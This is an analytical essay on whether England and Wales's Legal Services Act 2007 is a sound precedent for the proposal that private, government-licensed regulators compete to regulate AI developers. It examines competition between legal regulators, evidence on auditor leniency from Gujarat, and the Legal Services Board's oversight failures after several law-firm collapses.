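# The UK Legal Services Act 2007 as a precedent for regulatory markets in AI

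## The Legal Services Act and the case for regulatory markets

The Legal Services Act 2007 determines who may regulate lawyers in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own systems. Several bodies regulate the different branches of the profession, including one for solicitors, who advise clients and prepare cases, and another for barristers, who mostly argue in court. The Legal Services Board (LSB), a public body, oversees these regulators and does not ordinarily deal with lawyers themselves.

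The Act has also become a reference point in the debate over how to govern artificial intelligence. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, propose what they call a regulatory market, in which governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy regulation from one of them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) presents the Act as a promising, working example of something close to this. If this is right, the idea has a track record to examine, which most proposals for governing AI lack.

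### Why Parliament passed the Act

Lawyers in England and Wales used to regulate themselves. The Law Society, for instance, wrote and enforced the rules for solicitors and also lobbied on their behalf. A body with both jobs may write rules that suit its members.

In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, reviewed the self-regulating professions and found that several of their rules harmed competition and consumers. It blamed this on the professions being "run by producers largely on behalf of producers". According to Clark and Hadfield, the professions changed nothing in response. In 2004 a follow-up report by David Clementi, a banker, recommended the regime that Parliament enacted in 2007.

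Clementi was mainly concerned with competition between providers of legal services, and wanted more kinds of people and firms to be able to offer the same work. Competition between *regulators* is different, and the 2020 paper is not quite consistent about it. In one passage, Clark and Hadfield say the Act addressed capture (the control of a regulator by those it regulates) with the technique they propose, creating competing regulators. A few paragraphs later, they write that the system has several regulators because several legal professions had already been regulating themselves, and that nobody set out to create a regulatory market. The second account fits the history better, since the reformers inherited the multiple regulators and wanted to loosen the professions' control over the rules.

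### How the Act works

Under the Act, only an authorised person or firm may carry out the six "reserved legal activities": appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work, including giving general legal advice and drafting contracts and most wills. The restrictions are much broader in the United States and Canada, where, as Clark and Hadfield point out, anyone who applies legal knowledge to a client's circumstances needs a lawyer's licence.

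An approved regulator grants authorisation. The first approved regulators were the existing professional bodies, and other bodies can apply to the LSB for approval. The LSB judges each application against the regulatory objectives listed in the Act. Clark and Hadfield counted nine regulators of individual practitioners in 2019.

A professional body could keep its regulatory role only if it separated regulating its profession from representing it. The Law Society therefore set up the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) to write and enforce the rules for solicitors, while the Law Society continued to represent them. Clark and Hadfield call the SRA an approved regulator, but strictly the Law Society holds that title and the SRA is the front-line regulator. The distinction shows how close the new regulators remained to the old professions.

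The Act also allowed non-lawyers to own or manage law firms, which the old professional rules had prohibited. Such a firm is called an alternative business structure (ABS). Some of the approved regulators can license these firms as well as individual lawyers. The Regulatory Policy Institute (RPI) told a Ministry of Justice review that the change had allowed experiments that the old rules would have prevented, though it thought it was too early to judge the results.

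Lawyers and firms pay fees to their regulator, and the LSB has a say over those fees. The approved regulators in turn pay a levy that funds the LSB.

A solicitor who wants to conduct litigation must qualify, obtain authorisation from the SRA, pay its fee and follow its rules. The SRA reports to the LSB. If the SRA looks likely to fail the statutory objectives, the LSB can intervene in its work or, in extreme cases, seek to end its authority. The solicitor may never deal with the LSB, which describes itself as an "oversight regulator".

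### The regulatory markets model

Hadfield and Clark's scheme is similar in design. It has three actors: the government, the private regulators, and the targets (the firms that need regulating, here the companies that build or deploy AI).

The government first decides what regulation must achieve. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. A business or non-profit that wants to become a private regulator then applies for a licence and has to show that its methods deliver the outcome. The regulator chooses its own methods. It might write rules and send inspectors, or require a car company to hand over its vehicles' data and run software on them to look for dangerous driving.

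Every target must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for the service, but it may choose its regulator and switch to another. The regulator's power to impose requirements and collect fines comes from that contract and the government's authorisation. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a company in good standing with its licensed regulator is therefore in good standing with the government. The government audits the regulators' results and can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to their licences.

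*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) works through an example that aims to stop people using frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to make biological weapons. A small number of companies build these models. In the example, the government announces a date by which each of them must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which deliberately attacks a model to find out what harm it could help someone do. An expert group vets applicants for the licence by judging whether their methods warrant high confidence that a model would not help non-state actors, even skilled ones, to produce listed toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, so the required outcome starts as a judgement without a numerical threshold. More specific requirements or metrics follow as the experts learn.

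Letting companies choose their regulator is supposed to encourage research that a government budget cannot fund. A private regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way to reach the outcome will win clients, so it has a reason to invest in finding one. Clark and Hadfield accept that this competition needs protection, and suggest capping any one regulator's market share and requiring regulators to hand over a departing client's test results so that the next regulator doesn't have to start from scratch.

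In the model, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because their licences already set the quality they must deliver. Quality here means how far they achieve the public's goals. If two regulators both deliver the required accident rate, a car company can safely pick the cheaper one.

That only follows if the government can tell when a regulator falls short. If it cannot, the cheapest regulator may be the most lenient. Clark and Hadfield draw this lesson from the credit rating agencies, private firms that bond sellers pay to grade the safety of their bonds. They warn that with weak oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards, and they cite research in which one agency, Standard & Poor's, won back business after damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals.

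Cost and quality are also harder to separate in practice than they are in the model. In the same paper, Clark and Hadfield expect regulators to publicise safety gains relative to their competitors. In *Dædalus* in 2019, Hadfield described providers of regulation competing on "cost and quality" under a "superregulator" that licenses them. The most charitable reading is probably that the licence sets a minimum standard that regulators may compete to exceed. But the target pays for its regulation, and it will often have no reason to pay more for extra safety.

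### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark argue that regulatory markets are worth the trouble because the alternatives, regulating AI directly or leaving the details to industry, each have a flaw.

Hadfield and Clark call one gap in AI regulation the "technical deficit". Laws on AI require systems to be "fair" or "robust" without telling engineers what to build. Under Canada's toy rules, by contrast, a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Manufacturers can run that test, but no comparable test exists for a fair AI system, partly because statisticians have several measures of fairness and no system can satisfy them all. Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants will invent the missing tests, and they want a market that pays private firms to do it.

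A democratic deficit appears when governments leave the regulation of AI to industry. Private standards bodies now write much of the detail in AI regulation, and their committees draw mostly on employees of the companies that will adopt the standards. That was acceptable for screw threads and steel rails, but it is less so for a standard on bias in automated decisions, which involves choices about discrimination that courts and legislatures normally make. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the required outcomes, and private firms would supply only the means of achieving them.

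The democratic deficit has a fair counterpart in the Office of Fair Trading's complaint, because lawyers were also setting their own rules. The technical deficit has almost no counterpart, since regulators of solicitors in 2007 did not need new science to inspect a client account or discipline a dishonest practitioner, and Parliament was not trying to raise investment in regulatory research. Even a fully successful Act would therefore be evidence mainly about curing producer control. Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly to produce the tests that AI lacks, and the Act would be much weaker evidence about whether a market will do that.

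### How Hadfield and Clark have used the precedent

The model predates its application to AI. Hadfield and Clark trace it to chapter 10 of Hadfield's *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), which proposed it for regulating the global economy in general. Hadfield's *Legal Markets* (2019) linked the legal profession to AI regulation by arguing that lawyers' self-regulation does harm well beyond making lawyers expensive, because it deprives legal and regulatory technology of investment and delays the new forms of regulation that AI and other changes will require.

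In the 2020 paper, first released in December 2019, Clark and Hadfield examined four existing schemes that mix public and private regulation. They treated two as warnings: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator's delegation of safety checks to Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They were hopeful about the other two, an international programme in which private auditors inspect makers of medical devices on behalf of several governments, and the Legal Services Act, which they wrote "tracks all of the features of our regulatory market proposal".

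They reported that new types of provider had taken about a third of the legal market within three to six years and had higher rates of customer satisfaction. But they also found "little regulatory innovation", which they attributed to weak competition between regulators. This is hard to reconcile with their praise, because competition between regulators is one of the features of the proposal, arguably the defining one, and a scheme that mostly lacks it does not track all of them. It would have been safer to say that the scheme has the legal form of a regulatory market.

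Later versions of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and the 2026 journal version, restate the model without mentioning the Act. Both still cite the credit rating agencies and Boeing as failures of private regulation, but they also leave out the medical device audits, the other success cited earlier.

Hadfield's other 2026 paper instead discusses the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA is a weaker match in one way because, as Hadfield acknowledges, it has a monopoly. Hadfield also says FINRA differs from the bodies that regulate lawyers and doctors because a government agency regulates it. That contrast holds in the United States but not in England and Wales, where the LSB oversees the lawyers' regulators in much the same way.

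Both authors have ties to AI companies. The 2020 paper lists Clark at OpenAI and gives Hadfield an OpenAI affiliation alongside several academic ones. Their 2023 acknowledgments described Clark as a founder of Anthropic and Hadfield as a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. The 2026 journal article places Clark at Anthropic and Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Anthropic and OpenAI would both be regulated under the scheme and could choose their own regulator. The 2020 paper also includes a hypothetical in which OpenAI's safety and policy team leaves to become a private regulator. The proposal therefore comes partly from inside the industry it would govern, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

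### The two schemes side by side

The table sets the model against the Act as it stands in law and, where the two diverge, in practice.

| Feature | Regulatory markets model | Legal Services Act | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims | Government, as metrics or principles | Parliament, as regulatory objectives | Yes, though the Act has principles only |
| Who oversees the regulators | A government licensing agency | The LSB | Yes |
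| Who regulates | Independent firms and non-profits selling a service | Mostly professional bodies older than the Act, through separate regulatory arms | No |
| What is compulsory | A contract with a licensed regulator | Authorisation, for reserved legal activities only | Partly |
| Choice of regulator | Free, with easy switching | Tied to professional title for individuals; wider for firms | Mostly no |
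| Who pays | The target, at a price the market sets | The lawyer or firm, through fees the LSB can control | Partly |
| How regulators compete | On cost and efficiency | Very little | No |
| Final sanction | Loss of the licence | Loss of approved status | Yes, on paper |
| Reach | Ideally many countries | England and Wales | No |

Most of the matches are in the relation between the state and the regulators, while the mismatches are mostly between the regulators and their clients, where the market would have to be. The mismatch in the third row probably explains much of the rest. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators that exist to win business, whereas the SRA exists because solicitors needed a regulator once the Law Society could no longer do the job itself.

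### The argument from precedent

Clark and Hadfield never set their use of the Act out as a formal argument, and they drew design lessons from its weaknesses as well as encouragement from its existence. But for the Act to count as evidence that regulatory markets would work for AI, something like the following has to hold:

1. The Act created a regulatory market. Lawyers must obtain regulation from one of several approved regulators, and those regulators compete for them.
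2. The oversight works. The LSB keeps the regulators up to standard, so that competition would not turn into a race to be lenient.
3. Frontier AI resembles legal services in the respects that matter. There are enough targets to support several regulators, the government can measure whether regulation is succeeding, and someone can make good the losses when it fails.
4. Therefore a regulatory market can be expected to work for frontier AI.

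## Competition between regulators

A market in regulation needs regulators that can lose clients. Clark and Hadfield borrow a term from economics and call a regulator's position contestable if its clients can switch to a rival easily enough that the regulator has to worry about losing them. By this measure, the Legal Services Act did much more for competition between lawyers than between their regulators.

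Competition between legal professionals does not necessarily make their regulators compete. A house seller can hire a solicitor or a licensed conveyancer, a specialist in property transfers regulated by the Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC). The two compete for the work, so the seller may pay less for it. But their competition puts no pressure on the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors, unless the solicitor's firm could switch to the CLC and pay its fees there.

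### Livelier lawyers, settled regulators

Competition between lawyers did increase. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Review of the legal services market study in England and Wales* (2020) found that the number of ABS licences had trebled in five years. About 38% of ABS firms had introduced a new service, compared with 25% of other law firms, though innovative firms may be more likely to apply for the licence. ABS firms' disciplinary record was no worse than that of other firms, so the fear that outside owners would lower standards looks mistaken so far.

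The regulators' methods barely changed in the Act's first decade, and Clark and Hadfield blame professional titles. Each regulator oversees a title, such as solicitor or barrister, that takes years of prescribed education and training to earn. An individual who dislikes one regulator's rules would have to qualify again to escape them. Firms can switch more easily, but the new licensed firms entered the market only in 2012, and most had no choice of licensing body until after 2017. They still made up only about 10% of the market when Clark and Hadfield wrote. New providers could therefore win business from old ones without any regulator losing much. Clark and Hadfield think the Act's designers could have fixed this fairly easily if they had been trying to make regulators compete.

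The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) loosened its rules in November 2019, replacing its handbook with a shorter one and letting solicitors offer unreserved services to the public from firms that no legal regulator authorises. The Competition and Markets Authority had supported the second change in 2016. Competition from other regulators probably had little influence on these changes, since hardly any firms were leaving the SRA.

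### How many firms have switched

For years the SRA's rules discouraged firms from leaving. The SRA treated a firm that moved to another regulator as if it were closing, so the firm had to buy six years of "run-off" insurance against late claims. Legal Futures' *Law Society and CLC clash on switching regulators* put the cost at up to two or three times the firm's annual premium. The SRA eventually dropped the requirement. Two firms then moved to the CLC outright, as the Law Gazette reported, and three more moved their conveyancing work into separate firms regulated by the CLC.

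Paul Hajek, whose small conveyancing firm near Bristol switched regulator on 1 October 2018, wondered in *All change* whether such moves would be isolated or the start of a trend. They seem to have been isolated. Figures that the Law Gazette obtained in about 2022 show that eight firms left the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for the Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC) over five years, while seven others split off their conveyancing or set up a sister company under the CLC. The eight were fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 10,300 firms that the SRA regulated at the time. According to an SRA protocol, the Legal Services Board later reviewed switching between all the regulators and found that the level remained low and that the arrangements posed no material risk to consumers.

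The same few moves matter more to the CLC. The Law Gazette counted eight firms that had moved to it from the SRA and three from CILEx Regulation, which regulates legal executives (lawyers who mostly qualify while working). Together they made up 5% of the 221 practices the CLC regulated at around that time. The CLC actively recruits firms and promotes its expertise. In a letter to the Law Gazette, it said that firms came for regulation suited to conveyancing, not for lower fees, since its fees were higher than the SRA's. It had cut its fee rates by 20% in 2016, and after the letter it cut them by a further 10% in 2018 and 30% in 2020, which together halved them. It is unclear whether competition caused these cuts, but this is roughly how Hadfield and Clark expect a private regulator to behave.

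Some obstacles to switching lie outside any regulator's control. Mortgage lenders keep panels of approved conveyancers, and the CLC told the CMA that a few panels admitted only firms regulated by the SRA. A firm that left the SRA could therefore lose clients even if its new regulator were just as good.

The SRA remains far larger than its rivals. The Law Gazette put the SRA's share of the regulated market at 80% in about 2022. Its share of spending was similar in 2013, when it spent £64.9 million, compared with about £7 million for the barristers' regulator and less than £3 million for the CLC. The smallest regulator, for specialists in legal costs, had one employee.

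### The legal executives' aborted move

In the largest proposed switch, CILEX, the professional body for about 20,000 legal executives, wanted to move regulation of the whole profession from CILEx Regulation to the SRA. The proposal became public in July 2022. The SRA's board agreed to take on the legal executives, but the Law Society opposed the move, and only the Law Society could approve the necessary change to the SRA's articles of association (Legal Futures, *SRA agrees to take over regulation of CILEX members*). CILEx Regulation considered going to court.

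The SRA and CILEX have ended talks on transferring the regulation of legal executives to the SRA. In its draft business plan for 2026–27, the SRA said it would do no further work on the transfer, given "the need to focus on our current remit". Its chief executive told Legal Futures that she couldn't rule it out forever but that it was not part of her plan (*SRA and CILEX end talks on transferring regulation of legal executives*). CILEX still wants to streamline regulation, partly because many of its members work in firms regulated by the SRA and so answer to two regulators. CILEx Regulation maintains that the transfer would be unlawful.

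The proposed SRA transfer resembled a regulatory market in that a dissatisfied client tried to change regulators. But the client was a professional body acting for its members, and the transfer would have made the dominant regulator bigger. Some legal executives switched on their own. The CLC normally gains up to ten of them a year, but the Law Gazette reported that 112 converted in a single year while the transfer was under discussion. The CLC attributed some of the surge to uncertainty about who would regulate them. So individuals can switch when they are able to obtain another title and have a strong enough reason, though 112 is still a small fraction of 20,000.

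### The case for fewer regulators

Clark and Hadfield think this system has too little competition. Stephen Mayson, a law professor who led an independent review of legal services regulation, thinks it has too many regulators. His 2020 report proposed a single regulator for the whole sector, independent of the professional bodies. A lawyer's title would no longer determine who regulated them, and there would be no rival regulator to switch to. Everyone who provides legal services, qualified or not, would have to register, and the rules would be stricter for riskier work.

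PM Law, a group of law firms regulated by the SRA, collapsed in 2026. Mayson called the collapse the "predictable outcome" of a regulatory structure built for a different market (Hilborne, 2026). It was at least the fourth failure in six years of a firm with much the same business model, which was to grow by acquiring other firms. In each case, he argued, the regulator didn't connect the information it had, investigated too slowly and didn't escalate the problem properly.

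All four firms were under the same regulator, however, so the division of the profession between several regulators can't be the whole explanation. The SRA itself held most of the information that nobody put together. A single regulator might have clearer powers and rules better matched to risk, which is most of what Mayson wants, but it could be just as slow. The collapses don't show that competition would have helped either, since a firm heading for trouble has no obvious reason to seek out a more vigilant regulator.

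The CMA initially saw both benefits and risks in competition between regulators. Its *Legal services market study* (2016) recognised that competition could push regulators to become more efficient and drop disproportionate rules. Some firms that did only unreserved work had sought regulation the law didn't require, apparently because they valued the regulated status. But the CMA also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which regulators cut protections below the level that is best for society to attract firms. It found no evidence that this or the other risks of having several regulators were having a significant effect.

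The absence of a race to the bottom among legal regulators shows little about what would happen in a real market for regulation, because these regulators hardly compete. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers is a partial exception. It does compete, and nobody has shown that it does so by being lenient, but the evidence covers a few dozen firms at most.

By 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was closer to the view of Mayson, the independent reviewer. It thought the case for wholesale reform had grown stronger and saw "considerable merits" in a simpler structure. Having several regulators made it hard to coordinate changes and left a bias towards the status quo. The Legal Services Board (LSB), which oversees the regulators, had told the CMA that it doubted whether the smaller ones had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex work, including the implications of AI. The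 LSB, too, favoured a single regulator. All three wanted a simpler system, and none proposed to fix the existing one by increasing competition between regulators.

### Would private regulators compete on leniency?

There has been too little competition between legal services regulators to show whether competing regulators would go easy on their clients. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence. The auditors there measured pollution but didn't write the rules, so they did only part of a private regulator's job. However, the firms they checked chose and paid them, as AI developers would choose and pay their regulators.

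Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with that regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

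- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the existing system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Competition had driven the average price of an audit down to about 24,000 rupees, below the roughly 40,000 it cost to do an honest one at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all their measurements.

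Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen them, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. In response, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

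Hadfield and Clark answer the worry about leniency by arguing that licensing holds quality fixed. But Gujarat's auditors already needed something like a licence. The state recertified them every two years, capped each team at 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. These rules are in some ways stricter than those Hadfield and Clark suggest. They failed because the state regulator assumed the audit reports were unreliable and mostly gave them a cursory review.

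Clark and Hadfield also hope that private regulators will expose rivals who cheat. In Gujarat, the audit market continued even though the auditors knew about the cheating. The auditors, the plants and the state regulator all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

Defenders of regulatory markets can fairly say that Gujarat lacked the government auditing the model requires, and that reporting improved once someone checked the readings. But the researchers introduced the checks and took away the client's choice of auditor at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that checks tied to pay explain part of the improvement, though the auditors receiving the bonuses were still working for plants that hadn't picked them. Duflo and colleagues argue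 that checks alone would provide weak incentives, because an auditor who wants to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency. If they are right, this is a serious problem for Hadfield and Clark, whose scheme relies on the client's freedom to choose.

An overseer can stop a lenient rule more easily than lenient enforcement. In 2014 the SRA asked the LSB for permission to cut the minimum insurance that law firms must carry from £2 million to £500,000, and the LSB refused. It could do so because the cut was written into a proposed rule. A regulator that keeps its rules unchanged but enforces them leniently, which is the kind of leniency the Gujarat auditors sold, is much harder to catch.

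### When a regulator has two clients

Regulators of frontier AI would have far fewer clients. Suppose six developers split equally between three private regulators. The table shows what losing one client would cost one of these regulators, the SRA, the CLC, and a regulator in the larger market that Clark and Hadfield sketch, where five or ten regulators serve a thousand AI companies. It assumes that all clients of a regulator pay equal fees, which isn't true of law firms but is close enough for this comparison.

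| Regulator | Clients | Income lost if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SRA | About 10,300 firms | Just under 0.01% |
| CLC | About 220 practices | About 0.5% |
| One of five or ten regulators serving 1,000 AI companies | 100 to 200 | 0.5% to 1% |
| One of three regulators serving six frontier developers | 2 | 50% |

Competition has put too little pressure on legal regulators to improve, but in frontier AI it could make regulators too dependent on the companies they regulate. The Solicitors Regulation Authority can ignore the departure of a single firm, whereas an AI regulator with two clients might not survive losing one, and the client would know this. If the regulator decided a week before a launch that a model needed another month of tests, it might back down before the developer even mentioned leaving. A rival regulator that also had two clients could increase its income by half by winning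 that developer over.

There is some evidence that this kind of dependence affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that graded the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Every developer must have a regulator, so the threat to leave works only when the developer expects another regulator to be less strict. If all three regulators would insist on the extra month of tests, the developer gains nothing by moving.

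Clark and Hadfield warn that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must also be at risk of losing some of them. They propose caps on market share, low barriers to switching regulators and a global market as remedies, but none of these fits frontier AI very well.

A cap on market share is meant to stop one regulator from dominating. In the six-developer example, though, a regulator that gained a third client would have half the market. Any cap below 50% would prevent every regulator from taking on another client, so developers could only swap regulators with each other or wait for a new regulator to enter. A cap of 50% or more would let developers switch more freely but would also let two regulators take the whole market.

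Making it easier to switch regulators would help in legal services, where regulators are too secure. It would not reduce a regulator's dependence on each client, and might increase it.

A global market helps most when different countries have different companies to regulate. Clark and Hadfield's model is the international audit programme for medical devices, which had 2,711 participating manufacturers by August 2018. Frontier AI developers already sell worldwide. Letting one regulator cover a developer in thirty countries would make the contract more valuable and could pay for better research, but it wouldn't give regulators more clients. Chinese developers would add to the number of clients if they and their government accepted the same regulators, which seems unlikely at present.

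A more promising route is for regulators to earn income outside frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield expect a private regulator to start with a narrow licence and then apply to cover more kinds of AI system. A regulator that also tested medical software and delivery drones could better afford to lose a frontier developer as a client. But it would need specialist staff for each field, and frontier work might still bring in most of its income.

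Regulators could compete more easily in AI than in legal services because no professional titles tie developers to one regulator. A developer could switch without retraining its engineers, and the move might take only weeks if the old regulator had to hand over its test results. Professional titles have done more than any other obstacle to protect legal regulators from competition. Without them, a developer's threat to leave would be much more credible.

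## Government oversight of the regulators

Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to catch private regulators that are too lenient with their clients. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board (LSB) has this job. Between October 2023 and February 2026, three large failures among firms regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) raised doubts about whether the LSB was doing its job.

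### The LSB's powers

The LSB has six enforcement powers, which it can use when a regulator's action or inaction harms, or is likely to harm, a regulatory objective. The table lists them from mildest to most severe. Its sources are the Legal Services Board's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* (2026) and, for the 2018 censure, So's *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026).

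| Power | What the LSB can do | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets (section 31) | Set targets and monitor progress | SRA, March 2026 |
| Directions (section 32) | Order a regulator to take specific steps | SRA, May 2025 |
| Public censure (section 35) | Publicly condemn a serious failure | Law Society, 2018; SRA, March 2026 |
| Fines (section 37) | Take up to 5% of the regulator's income from regulation | None |
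| Intervention (section 41) | Take over the regulator's work, or nominate someone who will | None |
| Cancellation (section 45) | End a body's status as an approved regulator | None |

In 2018, the LSB censured the Law Society for breaking the rules that keep the SRA independent of it. The LSB was using its powers for their original purpose, but the case had little to do with how well the SRA regulated solicitors. The LSB first issued directions in 2025, eighteen years after the Act.

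The LSB's policy is normally to try informal methods before imposing sanctions, so a short list of sanctions doesn't prove that it has neglected oversight. In 2025, for instance, the barristers' regulator volunteered undertakings on its performance, and the LSB did not use its formal powers.

The formal powers are slow to use, however. Before issuing directions, the LSB must consult the Lord Chancellor (the minister responsible for justice), the competition authority, a consumer panel and the head of the judiciary, and must let the regulator respond. The fines are also small. If the SRA's income equalled the £64.9 million it spent in 2013, the maximum fine would be about £3.2 million. Solicitors would probably pay it through their regulatory fees.

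### Axiom Ince, SSB Group and PM Law

Axiom Ince grew quickly by merging with and buying other law firms. When it stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of client money was missing, and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. The Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince* (2025) explained that the owner also held the firm's main compliance posts, including the one for finance.

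The LSB hired Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that the SRA does not regulate, to examine what the SRA had done before the collapse. Carson McDowell concluded that the SRA had responded inadequately to the risks and had not taken all the steps it could or should have. The LSB published this review in October 2024. In May 2025, almost 20 months after the firm closed, it issued directions giving the SRA a year to improve how it spots risky acquisitions, protects client money and deals with firms where one person holds too many of the controls.

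By then a second firm, SSB Group, had failed. The no-win, no-fee firm in Sheffield went into administration (a form of insolvency) in January 2024, and its clients received unexpected bills for thousands of pounds. The SRA had received more than 100 reports about SSB between January 2019 and March 2024. According to So, the SRA's staff missed the pattern, relied too heavily on information from SSB itself and did not use their legal powers to obtain evidence. The LSB published an independent review in October 2025. In March 2026, 26 months after the firm failed, the LSB censured the SRA and required it to set performance targets. The SRA accepted the findings.

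PM Law, a group of 12 connected firms also based in Sheffield, shut down suddenly in February 2026. The SRA suspects a fraud of about £40 million. This time the SRA commissioned its own independent review, from the law firm Jenner & Block, and published it. Rose (2026), in *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law*, set out how much the SRA had known:

- It carried out forensic investigations of firms in the group in 2023 and 2025, and nobody told the 2025 investigator about the earlier one.
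- In the first half of 2024 it recorded PM Law as an "accumulator", a firm that grows by acquiring others.
- In August 2024 it rated the group high risk, and staff discussed it at an internal risk meeting the following month.
- Nobody on the board, or among the executives and their deputies, knew about the risks before February 2026.

The 2025 investigator got the bank to confirm the account balances, but didn't examine the statements in detail and missed several obvious warning signs.

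PM Law collapsed about eight months into the year that the LSB had given the SRA to carry out the Axiom Ince directions. Directions can't transform an organisation in eight months, and it would be unfair to judge them on this case alone. But the SRA had rated PM Law high risk ten months after Axiom Ince closed, and it did not need new rules to tell its own senior managers about the rating.

The LSB moved faster after PM Law. In May 2026 it asked for an independent audit of the SRA's progress and used its information powers to find out how the SRA was handling other high-risk firms. By then the SRA was subject to directions, targets and a censure at the same time, a combination the Legal Services Board (2026) called exceptional in the history of legal services regulation. By early September the LSB had decided to keep these measures, demand a single improvement plan and more frequent independent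 checks, and begin setting further targets. In all three cases, though, it took formal action against the SRA only after the firm had failed.

### What the LSB could see

In 2022 the LSB adopted what the Law Society calls a "light touch" model of assurance, which relied on regulators to report on themselves. In the New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026), the Law Society's president argued that, because of this model, the LSB formed a positive view of the SRA from the SRA's own information while major failures were under way.

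The Law Society is not neutral, since the LSB had censured it and its members help to fund both bodies. But Richard Lloyd, whom the government appointed to review the LSB, came to a similar view. The Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026) records his finding that the LSB's assessments had identified some weaknesses at the SRA without indicating how serious they were.

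Part of the trouble was that the LSB assessed whether a regulator was well led, had an effective approach and ran its operations well, using evidence such as how quickly it worked and how it governed itself. Lloyd pointed out that a regulator can do well on all of these without reducing harm to the public. Lloyd also wanted the LSB to make better use of the Office for Legal Complaints, which runs the ombudsman for dissatisfied clients. Complaints give an overseer evidence that doesn't come from the regulator it is checking.

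The same difficulty affects the evidence that the SRA has improved. The SRA says it is changing from an organisation that mostly investigates to one that also supervises firms and spots risks early. It has reorganised how it assesses risk, started a pilot of closer supervision and decided to require firms that hold client money to file annual accountants' reports. Its proposed strategy for 2027–30 would extend supervision to risks across the whole market (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*).

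In *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026), the audit that the LSB had asked for, the consultancy Berkeley Partnership graded the 60 steps in the SRA's plan for complying with the directions. It judged that the SRA had fully met 48 and partly met 5. The other 7 were not yet due or depended on outside approval, in some cases from the LSB. But Berkeley could not yet find enough evidence that the new processes worked in practice, for example by leading the SRA to identify risks earlier.

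Berkeley's evidence came mostly from the SRA's own documents and nine interviews, six of them with the people responsible for the plan. This is a reasonable way to check whether an organisation has written new procedures, but a weaker way to find out whether the SRA already regulates another firm with problems like PM Law's. The LSB seems to have recognised this, because it refused to lift the directions and said it wanted independent evidence of results.

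### Where the call for evidence has led

The Law Society made its complaint in response to a call for evidence the Ministry of Justice issued in early 2026 for Lloyd's review. Lloyd reported in July that the LSB had "lost its way", that it had taken on too many policy projects, and that its oversight had fallen short of what Parliament could reasonably expect. When it did take enforcement action, the process was lengthy and prescriptive. The LSB's chair accepted some of the responsibility for the system's failure to protect consumers.

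Lloyd wanted the LSB to concentrate on supervising regulators, with more expertise and better data but no larger budget. For the longer term, Lloyd recommended that the ministry design a new regulatory framework by 2029. In November the ministry accepted all the recommendations and promised a comprehensive review of legal services regulation, but said it could not fully commit to the 2029 date (Rose, 2026, *Government backs "comprehensive review" of legal services regulation*).

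Two weeks later the House of Commons justice committee described the LSB as "underpowered" and suggested a single regulator. *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation* (Rose, 2026) reported that the barristers' professional body opposes a single regulator. The government says it will set out its approach to the review in 2027. The call for evidence has led to a reset of the LSB and a promise of another review, but no change to the Act.

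### Is losing the licence a credible threat?

In a regulatory market, the government's strongest threat is to take away a private regulator's licence. The equivalent under the Act is cancelling a regulator's designation, and it is hard to imagine the LSB using this power against the regulator of solicitors.

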